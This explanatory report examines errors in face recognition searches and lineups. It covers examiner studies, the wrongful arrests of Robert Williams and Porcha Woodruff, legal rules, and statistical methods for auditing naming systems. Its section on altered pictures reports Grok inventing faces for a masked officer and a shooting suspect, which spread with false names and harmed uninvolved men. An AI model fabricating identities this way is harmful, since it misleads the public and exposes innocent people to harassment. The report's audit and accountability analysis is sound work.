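In many police forces, a trained examiner reviews the software's best matches before a witness sees any of them. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people do this with Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar. In half the trials, the researchers replaced the least similar of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the match or say there was none.

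| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review matches | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers checked about 60 such lists a day, yet they did no better than untrained people. Years of service made no measurable difference in either professional group. The specialists did much better, mainly because they chose fewer wrong faces. They missed true matches about as often as everyone else. With only seven specialists, it is hard to tell whether training, natural ability or regular feedback explains their advantage.

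In an earlier study that White and colleagues cite, people made errors in about 30% of trials when they looked for a match among ten photographs that human researchers had chosen. The passport task was harder partly because pictures of the same person were often taken years apart. That age gap can't explain the errors people made when the person wasn't among the photographs. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the software's ability to find very similar strangers in a huge database.

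Better software may even make the examiner's job harder. Argueta and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Clothier and others in which a newer algorithm produced more confusing lists than an older one, and examiners made more mistakes whether or not the right person was on the list. They also describe a 2018 study by Heyer and others that compared lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. Longer lists are more likely to include the right person, but they led to more false matches and fewer correct ones.

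### Deference to a suggestion

Face search software usually shows other information alongside the faces, which may include a score or criminal record for each candidate. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested the effect of both on 149 people recruited online. Participants compared a picture of a criminal with pictures of three candidates, who were all look-alikes and presumably innocent.

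In one task, the researchers randomly gave the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the criminal, with an average of 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But the scores didn't affect whom they accused. Participants chose the three candidates almost equally often, and only a quarter said none of them was the criminal.

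In the other task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, another as having been in prison at the time and the third as having served in the Coast Guard. Participants most often accused the one with the criminal record. A record can be evidence of who committed a crime, but it isn't evidence of whether two faces match. If the record influenced the examiner's decision, an investigator who later weighs both would be counting the record twice.

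The participants weren't professional examiners, and they don't seem to have paid close attention. Only 21 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had seen. That may have weakened the effect of the scores. Stewart and Kukucka also cite an experiment with professional fingerprint examiners, who were more likely to declare a match with the first print on a list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list.

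A plain verdict may influence people more than a score does. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports an experiment in which people judged pairs of faces with help from a real, highly accurate system. Most pairs matched. When participants saw only the system's verdict of "match" or "mismatch", they quickly became more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more mismatches. They were also overconfident about pairs close to the system's threshold. The bias was smaller and slower to appear when they saw the similarity score. However, participants often overruled the system when it was right, so its help improved their accuracy only slightly.

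People can defer to other people in the same way. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants learned what a super-recogniser, someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had supposedly decided. They were more accurate and more confident when this decision was right than when it was wrong. Participants who were good at recognising faces were just as susceptible to this influence as the others.

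These experiments support different advice about scores. Some fingerprint examiners want to remove them and shuffle the candidates, while the study of face pairs recommends always showing the score. Sequential unmasking can combine the two. The examiner judges the shuffled faces first, then sees the scores and can still use them to spot a borderline match.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A detective sent a still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, who searched it against about 49 million photographs. According to Argueta and colleagues, the software returned 243 candidates, and the examiner picked the one ranked ninth, an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams.

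The police then put Williams in a six-photo lineup, but the person who viewed it was not a witness to the theft. She was a security contractor who had only watched the video. Kovera (2023), in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, reviewed the procedure for Williams's lawyers and found many problems with it:

- The contractor knew that face recognition had already produced a suspect.
- The lead detective, who knew which photograph was Williams's, was in the room.
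- The fillers came from saved photographs, so they probably resembled the thief less than Williams did.
- The thief's hat and the poor lighting hid much of his face.
- Nobody recorded how confident the contractor was.

The contractor took seven minutes to choose Williams, with the still from the video in front of her. Kovera treats the delay as another warning sign, since accurate witnesses usually choose within seconds. That argument is less convincing here, because those findings come from people choosing from memory, and comparing two photographs carefully takes time.

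Identifying someone isn't easy even with the picture in view. Kovera cites an experiment in which people compared a live person with ten photographs. When the person wasn't in any of them, 38% still chose one of the photographs, compared with about 21% of people who worked from memory.

In the Notre Dame experiment, the witness's memory was at least separate from the image the software searched, but the contractor had only the same video as the software. A shadow that made the thief look like Williams could have misled both, so her choice added very little evidence.

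Police arrested Williams in January 2020 outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an account by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, calls it the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face match. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) says that he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and that detectives had not taken statements from people who were in the shop.

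### The arrest of Porcha Woodruff

Porcha Woodruff's case did involve a real witness. In January 2023, a man told Detroit police that he had spent several hours with a woman he didn't know, and that one of her associates had then robbed him at gunpoint and taken his car. The next day, a woman returned his phone to a petrol station. The detective thought she matched the man's description of the woman and requested a face search using an image of her from the station's security video.

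According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the search produced 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them to one, Woodruff, and two colleagues approved his choice. The court found no evidence of how he had narrowed them. If his colleagues saw his answer before they looked at the pictures, they may have added little independent checking. The image was low quality, and a hat covered the forehead, eyebrows and hairline of the woman in it.

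A different detective prepared a lineup that included an eight-year-old booking photograph of Woodruff. The victim chose her and said he had seen the woman in person for hours. The detective leading the case was present and asked the victim whether he was sure, and he said yes.

There was already other evidence about the woman's name. The victim had said she was called Trinidad. The man police caught driving the stolen car had also identified her from a picture as Trinidad, and said they were Facebook friends. The name could have been an alias, but it wasn't Woodruff's, and it came from two people who knew or had met the woman, so it was a lead that didn't depend on anyone's judgement of her face.

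Police arrested Woodruff on 16 February, when she was eight months pregnant. The lead detective realised at once that Woodruff couldn't be the woman in the video, but said she had no power to disregard the warrant. Woodruff spent about ten hours in custody and went to hospital afterwards with contractions. A judge dismissed the charges on 7 March.

Woodruff sued the detective and lost in August 2025. The judge called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but found that Woodruff had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause, the level of suspicion an arrest requires. The ACLU had argued that the face search tainted the lineup. The judge found the ACLU's points about the technology compelling but didn't rule on them, because Woodruff's lawyer had declined to make that argument. The lawyer planned to appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking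 loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025).

Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests in which a witness chose the wrong person from a lineup after a face search. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports a total of more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that a Tennessee grandmother sued for $10 million in September 2026 after being detained for six months over bank thefts in North Dakota. These counts can't provide an error rate because they leave out searches that led to the right person and mistakes that never became public.

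### Requiring other evidence

The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026) bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect they identified through a face search unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). It turns the general advice to have evidence before a lineup into a legal duty for these cases.

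The rule would probably have prevented both Detroit lineups. Kovera found no specific evidence against Williams apart from the face match, and the court's account of Woodruff's case includes none against her from before the lineup.

Other evidence can raise the probability of guilt more than a witness's choice does. Suppose a face match leaves a 10% chance that the suspect is guilty. A witness picking the suspect from a lineup would raise this to 23%, based on the figures for the largest gallery in the Notre Dame experiment. Now suppose the police first find phone records that would be ten times as likely if the suspect were guilty as if the suspect were innocent. The probability rises to 53% before the lineup and 75% after the witness picks the suspect, which still leaves a 25% chance that the suspect is innocent.

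The Indiana rule doesn't define how strong the other evidence must be, or expressly require it to be independent of the suspect's appearance. An officer who thinks the suspect looks like the man in the video might count that as other evidence, although it mostly repeats the comparison the search made. Breaking the lineup rules doesn't automatically exclude the identification. Under a neighbouring section of the Indiana Code (2026), a defendant can use the violation to support a claim of mistaken identification.

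Detroit's rules are stricter on both points. The city settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, and the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the main terms. Police may not hold a lineup based on a face search unless they also have "independent and reliable evidence" linking the suspect to the crime. They also may not arrest someone based only on a search and the lineup that directly follows it. The city agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

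A rule about lineups can't help when police go straight from a match to an arrest. Alain Vizcay Osorio says police in Kentucky did this in 2024, when they arrested him for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling doesn't settle whether a witness's choice from a lineup counts as corroboration. The Notre Dame results suggest that it should count for much less than it would if police had found the suspect in some other way.

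### Pictures that AI has altered

Members of the public also act on AI output, with no examiner or court to check it. An AI system can mislead people without naming anyone, by producing a face that others then try to identify.

On 7 January 2026, a masked officer from the US immigration agency ICE shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. X users asked Grok to "unmask" him in stills from witnesses' videos. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334*, Grok generated an invented face, which spread widely with a false name, Steve Grove. At least two uninvolved men reportedly suffered harassment or damage to their reputations.

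The original pictures didn't show what was under the mask. An image generator can fill in a plausible nose, mouth and chin, but many different faces would fit the visible part equally well. Someone who recognises the finished face is therefore recognising features the software made up. A clear, detailed picture hides this uncertainty, much as a confident tone can hide the fact that a name is a guess.

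Altered pictures can also lead people to reject a suspect. After the activist Charlie Kirk was killed at a Utah university in September 2025, the FBI released security-camera images of a person of interest. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* describes how X users asked Grok to enhance them, and Grok produced an image of a different-looking man. When the authorities released a booking photograph of Tyler Robinson, whom they accuse of the shooting, some people cited differences from the altered picture in the nose, mouth and chin as evidence that police had arrested the wrong man.

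The enhancement was visibly unreliable. The man's shirt in the FBI image had a US flag on it, with what looked like an eagle, and Grok turned the design into a white patch with random shapes. It also changed the shape of his sunglasses. When software gets details like these wrong, there is no reason to trust the facial details, which nobody can check against the original. Yet a Utah sheriff's office shared one of the altered pictures, with Grok's watermark still on it, as a "much clearer image of the suspect". The office later added that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced.

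An altered picture could do more damage if it reached an investigation. A face search that used it would look for people who match the invented features. A witness who saw it before a lineup might choose someone who looks like the picture rather than like the person at the scene. Investigators should use only the original image for searches and comparisons, however blurred it is, and ask witnesses whether they have seen an enhanced version.

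## Auditing a naming system in use

Lawsuits and news reports expose some false names, but only after the names have done harm. An operator who wants to find errors sooner must estimate how often the system is wrong without knowing who is in the pictures. Police have the same problem with lineups, and a study in Houston shows how known errors can help solve it.

### The Houston police study

In *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*, Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016) analysed 348 photo lineups that the Houston police held in robbery cases in 2013. All were double-blind, with five fillers and a suspect who was a stranger to the witness. A digit in the case number determined whether the witness saw the photographs together or one at a time. Witnesses who chose someone rated their confidence immediately. The table combines the two formats.

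| Confidence | Suspect chosen | Filler chosen | Share of choices that fell on the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 22% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 46% |
| High | 71 | 17 | 81% |

In the other 130 lineups, the witness chose nobody.

The 104 filler choices, all mistakes, help estimate how many of the 114 suspect choices were also mistakes. In a fair lineup, witnesses should choose an innocent suspect about as often as any one filler. Witnesses confidently chose fillers 17 times, an average of 3.4 times for each of the five filler positions. Some of those choices came from lineups that included the culprit, so the expected number of times witnesses confidently chose an innocent suspect is below 3.4. Apart from chance variation, then, at least 95% of the 71 confident suspect choices were correct. The same calculation gives minimums of only 76% at medium confidence and 28% at low confidence.

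A more exact estimate requires an assumption about how many suspects were guilty. Wixted and colleagues first assumed that half were, which gives *n* = 174 lineups of each kind. In their simplest model, a witness either recognises the culprit or may guess at random. If *S* is the number of confident suspect choices and *F* the number of confident filler choices, the probability of a confident guess is

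*g* = 6*F* / (10*n* − 5*S* + *F*) = 102 / 1,402 = 0.073.

One guess in six falls on the suspect, so the 174 lineups with an innocent suspect should produce 174 × 0.073 / 6 = 2.1 confident mistakes. The other 68.9 of the 71 confident suspect choices, or 97%, would be correct. The model gives an accuracy of 87% at medium confidence and 64% at low confidence.

Wixted and colleagues then used a signal detection model to estimate the share of guilty suspects as well, even though nobody knows whether any particular suspect is guilty. Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020) explain how this works in *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*. Many filler choices could mean that witnesses have poor memories or that the police often have the wrong suspect, but the two produce different patterns of confidence. Better memories increase the number of confident suspect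 choices and reduce the number of hesitant ones, whereas a higher share of guilty suspects increases suspect choices without reducing the hesitant ones.

The model fitted the Houston pattern best with the culprit in 35% of the lineups. Wixted and Mickes report that fixing the share at 50% made the fit significantly worse. The lower share hardly changes the result for confident witnesses. With the published signal strengths and thresholds, the model still implies that about 97% of their identifications of the suspect were correct, compared with only about 50% of those made with low confidence.

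The police files offer a rough check. Officers recorded other evidence of guilt for 85% of suspects whom witnesses chose and 52% of suspects in lineups that witnesses rejected. The officers judged this themselves, but a review by the research team changed little.

### How unfair lineups could mislead the model

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 10,137 decisions from 13 experiments in which the researchers knew who was guilty. It estimated the overall share of guilty suspects well, but individual estimates were imprecise. In repeated samples of 1,000 decisions, the middle 80% of estimates spanned a range 15 to 20 percentage points wide, and Houston had only 348 lineups.

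The 35% also depends on the assumption that match signals vary as much for culprits as for innocent people. When Cohen and colleagues simulated culprits whose signals varied more, the model underestimated the share of guilty suspects. But its estimates of how often an identified suspect was guilty stayed accurate, so the 97% may be more reliable than the 35%.

Unfair lineups are a bigger problem. If the suspect stands out, witnesses choose him often and confidently even when he is innocent, so the model estimates that most suspects are guilty. In one experiment with strongly biased lineups, its estimate was close to 100% whatever the true share of guilty suspects.

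Steblay and Wells (2020), in *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*, found that biased lineups are common. They compiled fairness tests of 365 real lineups from eight American cities, in which participants who had read only the witness's description tried to pick out the suspect. Participants picked the suspect significantly more often than chance in 41% of the lineups and significantly less often in 20%.

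In the Houston lineups behind the 97% estimate, such readers picked the suspect 18% of the time on average, close to the expected one in six. But according to the study's supplement, *The Reliability of Eyewitness Identifications from Police Lineups*, seven of the 30 lineups tested were biased towards the suspect and four were biased away from him. These biases may partly cancel out in an overall error rate, but an innocent man who stands out in his lineup is still more likely to be picked.

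Fitzgerald, Tredoux and Juncu (2023), in *Estimation of eyewitness error rates in fair and biased lineups*, reanalysed ten datasets and found that, on average, only 3.78 of the six people in a lineup were plausible choices. If the same were true in Houston and the suspect was always one of the plausible choices, the 17 confident filler choices would be spread over 2.78 plausible fillers instead of five. Up to 6.1 innocent suspects could then have been chosen, and the guaranteed accuracy would fall from 95% to 91%. If only one filler were plausible, it would fall to 76%.

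Wixted and Mickes found no bias when they let the model estimate it, but with 348 lineups they could easily have missed a moderate one. The Houston data are good evidence that confident witnesses are usually right after a fair first lineup, but they can't establish the 97% figure to within a few percentage points.

### Adding known errors to a naming system

The operator of a face search system can also use fillers, by adding photographs of consenting volunteers who can't be the people the police are looking for. Any match to a volunteer is then a known error. Suppose a gallery has 90,000 real entries and 10,000 volunteers, and in one month searches return 236 matches to real entries and four to volunteers. There are nine real entries for each volunteer, so about 36 of the 236 matches, or 15%, are probably false. Four errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true figure could plausibly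 be from 4% to 39%.

The volunteers have to resemble the real entries in age, sex, ethnicity and picture quality. If they differ too much, the search will rarely match them, and the operator will underestimate its errors.

An auditor can test a multimodal model, which has no gallery, by mixing test pictures into its real traffic. The test pictures should show consenting people who have never appeared in public photographs, so that any name the model gives is a known error. They should have the same mix of blur, cropping and accompanying text as users' pictures, and neither the software nor any human reviewer should be able to recognise them as tests. In a police system, the auditor needs a way to cancel a false match before anyone acts on it.

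Suppose the system gives a confident name to 0.2% of the seeded strangers and 4% of users' pictures. Even if every user's picture showed a stranger, only 0.2% of the pictures would produce a confident false name. That is one in 20 of the confident names users receive. In general,

share of confident names that are false ≤ *a* / *r*,

where *a* is the rate of confident naming for seeded strangers and *r* is the rate for users' pictures. Like the 95% minimum for Houston, this limit doesn't require anyone to know the base rate. It covers only strangers, so the auditor should also seed pictures of people the system can name and count how often it confuses them with somebody else. If that rate is higher than *a*, it should replace *a* in the formula.

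These additional pictures also allow the auditor to estimate the base rate. If the system gives a confident name, right or wrong, to a share *t* of the nameable people, then the share of users' pictures that show such people is

*b* = (*r* − *a*) / (*t* − *a*).

With *t* at 60%, *b* is about 6%. This figure corresponds to the 35% estimate for Houston, but it is easier to obtain because the auditor measures *a* and *t* directly.

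Both formulas assume that the seeded pictures are typical. If pictures of real strangers often have a false name in the caption, and the system misnames those strangers twice as often as the seeded ones, the limit on false names rises from 5% to 10%.

### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose a system's true error rate is *e*. The probability that it makes no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a perfect result satisfies

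(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05, so *e* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 300 trials without an error, an auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Each error increases the number of trials needed to support the same limit.

| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Answers needed to show a rate below 1% |
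|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 475 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8 / *n* | 775 |
| 5 | 10.5 / *n* | 1,050 |

To show that fewer than 1% of high-confidence names are false, the auditor needs 300 high-confidence names, all of them correct. If the system gives such a name for only 4% of pictures, that takes about 7,500 pictures, and somebody has to check every name against independent evidence. Adding pictures of strangers avoids the checking but takes just as many pictures. When *r* is 4%, *a* has to be below 0.04% for *a*/*r* to be below 1%, and showing this takes 7,500 strangers without one high-confidence name.

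A good system can fail a test this strict. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving 300 answers without an error, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. An operator who repeats the test until the system passes will eventually approve a bad system. The auditor should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and report every attempt.

The trials must also be independent. Ten photographs of the same stranger are not ten separate trials, because a system that misnames her once will probably do so again. If there are *m* pictures of each person and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the effective number of trials is roughly

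*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If errors on pictures of the same person have a correlation of 0.5, testing a system on 300 pictures of 30 people, ten of each, is equivalent to testing it on about 55 independent pictures. A perfect result would then show only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 5.5%. Using one picture each of 300 people is much better.

### What the log must contain

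The Houston calculation works only because the police recorded every filler choice. If they had left out half of the 17 confident filler choices, the guaranteed accuracy of confident suspect choices would have appeared to be 98%, not 95%. Police files often have such gaps. Steblay and Wells cite a 2013 survey in which 37% of American police agencies said they didn't write a report when a witness failed to identify the suspect.

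A naming system should log every request, including those where it gave no name. The staged procedure, in which the model processes the image before it receives any text, produces most of the entries automatically.

| Entry | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The original image, before any cropping or enhancement | Run the request again and check whether the face was clear enough to use |
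| The first name, or lack of one, with the model's confidence | Measure accuracy before other information could affect the answer |
| All text the model received, with its source and time | Find out whether the name appeared in the text before the model gave it |
| Every later change to the name or confidence | See whether new information or pressure from a user caused the change |
| The versions of the model, instructions, search tool and gallery, and the threshold | Connect an error to the system that made it |
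| The outcome, and how anyone established it | Separate names with independent confirmation from names that people merely accepted |

The outcome will often remain unknown, and the log should record that too. People can complain only if they discover that the system has misnamed them, so counting every name without a complaint as correct would make the system look far too accurate. A better method is to investigate every name in a random sample, including those nobody has questioned.

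Such a log contains faces and names, so it could do serious harm if it leaked. The operator needs to restrict access and set a deletion date. Unless a person has agreed to a longer period, the operator should keep their records only long enough to investigate a complaint.

### Errors by demographic group

A low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. If a system misnames 0.1% of the people in a group that makes up 90% of its traffic, and 4.1% of everyone else, its overall error rate is 0.5%. An audit of 300 pictures with the same mix would include only 30 from the smaller group, and there is a 28% chance that none of those would show an error. The auditor needs about 300 error-free answers from each group to show that the group's error rate is below 1%.

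In 2019, NIST found that most of the face recognition algorithms it tested were more accurate for some groups than for others. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports NIST's finding that searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots produced more false positives for African American women. Some algorithms avoided this problem, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

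Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that demographic gaps persisted in NIST's September 2026 results for comparisons of two photographs, even though different algorithms had taken the lead. Gallery searches have gaps too, such as one algorithm's 80-fold difference between East Asian women and East European men. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* is a good place for a buyer to start because it lists how both kinds of error vary with age, sex and race for each algorithm, but it can't replace an audit of the buyer's own gallery, cameras and threshold.

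A single fairness score is also a poor basis for choosing a system. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research in which the testing company Fime and academic partners concluded that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. The invented figures below show one reason.

| System | False naming, group A | False naming, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
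| X | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Y | 1% | 2% | 2 |

System Y misnames people in group B 20 times as often as System X does, even though it looks fairer by the ratio. Auditors should publish the misnaming rate for every group, with the number of trials behind each rate. They should also report how often the system fails to name people it should have named, since a system could avoid false names for one group by almost never naming anyone in it.

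Seeded pictures make this easier because volunteers can state their own age, sex and ethnicity. With users' photographs, the auditor would have to guess these, and some guesses would be wrong.

### Retesting after an update

An audit applies only to the version tested. A new model may recognise more people and so have more names to give by mistake. A new search tool, a larger gallery or a small change to the instructions can also alter the results, even if the model is the same.

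The most efficient way to test an update is to run the same pictures through the old and new versions and count how many answers get worse and how many get better. Comparing overall error rates would take many more pictures to detect the same change. The operator should also repeat the tests with captions and suggested names, because an update can improve recognition while making the model more likely to accept a user's suggestion.

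Test pictures gradually become less useful. If the developer trains a later model on them, the model may learn not to name the people in them but still misname other strangers. The auditor should keep some pictures secret and regularly add new ones. Continuous seeding also helps when a company changes its model without announcing it. With 150 strangers a week, an auditor would have 300 new trials every two weeks, enough to detect a large deterioration but not a small one.

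### Who can audit from outside

Government laboratories such as NIST can compare the algorithms that developers submit under the same conditions. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that developers new to NIST's gallery-search tests must now first reach a minimum accuracy at comparing two photographs. This will save NIST from running large tests on poor software, but it will also make the published results better than those of the market as a whole. NIST doesn't test how a particular police force uses the software it buys.

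Researchers can study real lineups if an agency cooperates, as Houston's did, though taking part may make officers more careful than usual. In another 369 Houston lineups, the detective on the case showed the photographs but couldn't see which one the witness was looking at. In a sample of these, people who read the witness's description picked the suspect 28% of the time, compared with 18% when a different officer ran the lineup. Wixted and colleagues suggest that detectives may build fairer lineups when they know a colleague will see them.

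Some agencies release records only when a court forces them to. Steblay and Wells obtained lineups from Chicago and Evanston, Illinois, through a freedom of information lawsuit, and found that 68% of the Chicago lineups they tested were biased against the suspect. The settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit required Detroit to audit its past cases.

Anyone with an account and some volunteers can measure how often a public chatbot misnames strangers (*a*). But only the company knows how often the chatbot gives confident names to its users (*r*), so an outsider can't calculate what share of those names may be false. An outsider also can't be sure that two answers came from the same version. A useful outside audit therefore needs access to the logs and advance notice of updates. The auditor should also be able to submit test pictures without telling the company which ones they are, and to publish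 the results without its approval.

### What incident databases can show

Incident databases collect public reports of harm involving AI, which are useful for showing that a particular failure is possible. The AI Incident Database has an entry on Grok inventing a face for a masked immigration officer, and every audit should include pictures of masked people for this reason. Each entry also links to news reports, where an investigator can look for the original posts.

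The entries can be no more reliable than those reports. The one on the masked officer is based on a single article, and the AI Incident Database entry on "Edward Crabtree", the false name Grok gave the Bondi Beach bystander, is based on three. Both use words such as "reportedly", and software assigned their risk categories. Neither includes the model version or a full record of what Grok had read, so neither is enough to establish why Grok made the mistake.

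Nobody can calculate an error rate from the entries either, because they don't include the number of requests. Ten false names would be alarming among 1,000 answers but not among ten million. Counting entries doesn't even give the number of errors, because the database groups similar cases as variants of the first, and a description can leave errors out. Grok misidentified the bystander in the Bondi Beach incident as Crabtree and as an Israeli hostage, but the description covers only the name Crabtree.

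Press attention is also a poor measure of harm. The database lists 24 reports about a woman publicly shamed for jaywalking because of her picture on the side of a bus, but only one about the masked officer, although that incident reportedly harmed at least two uninvolved men. Grok also answers in public on X, where journalists can see its mistakes, while a private chatbot could give thousands of people the same false name without producing an entry.
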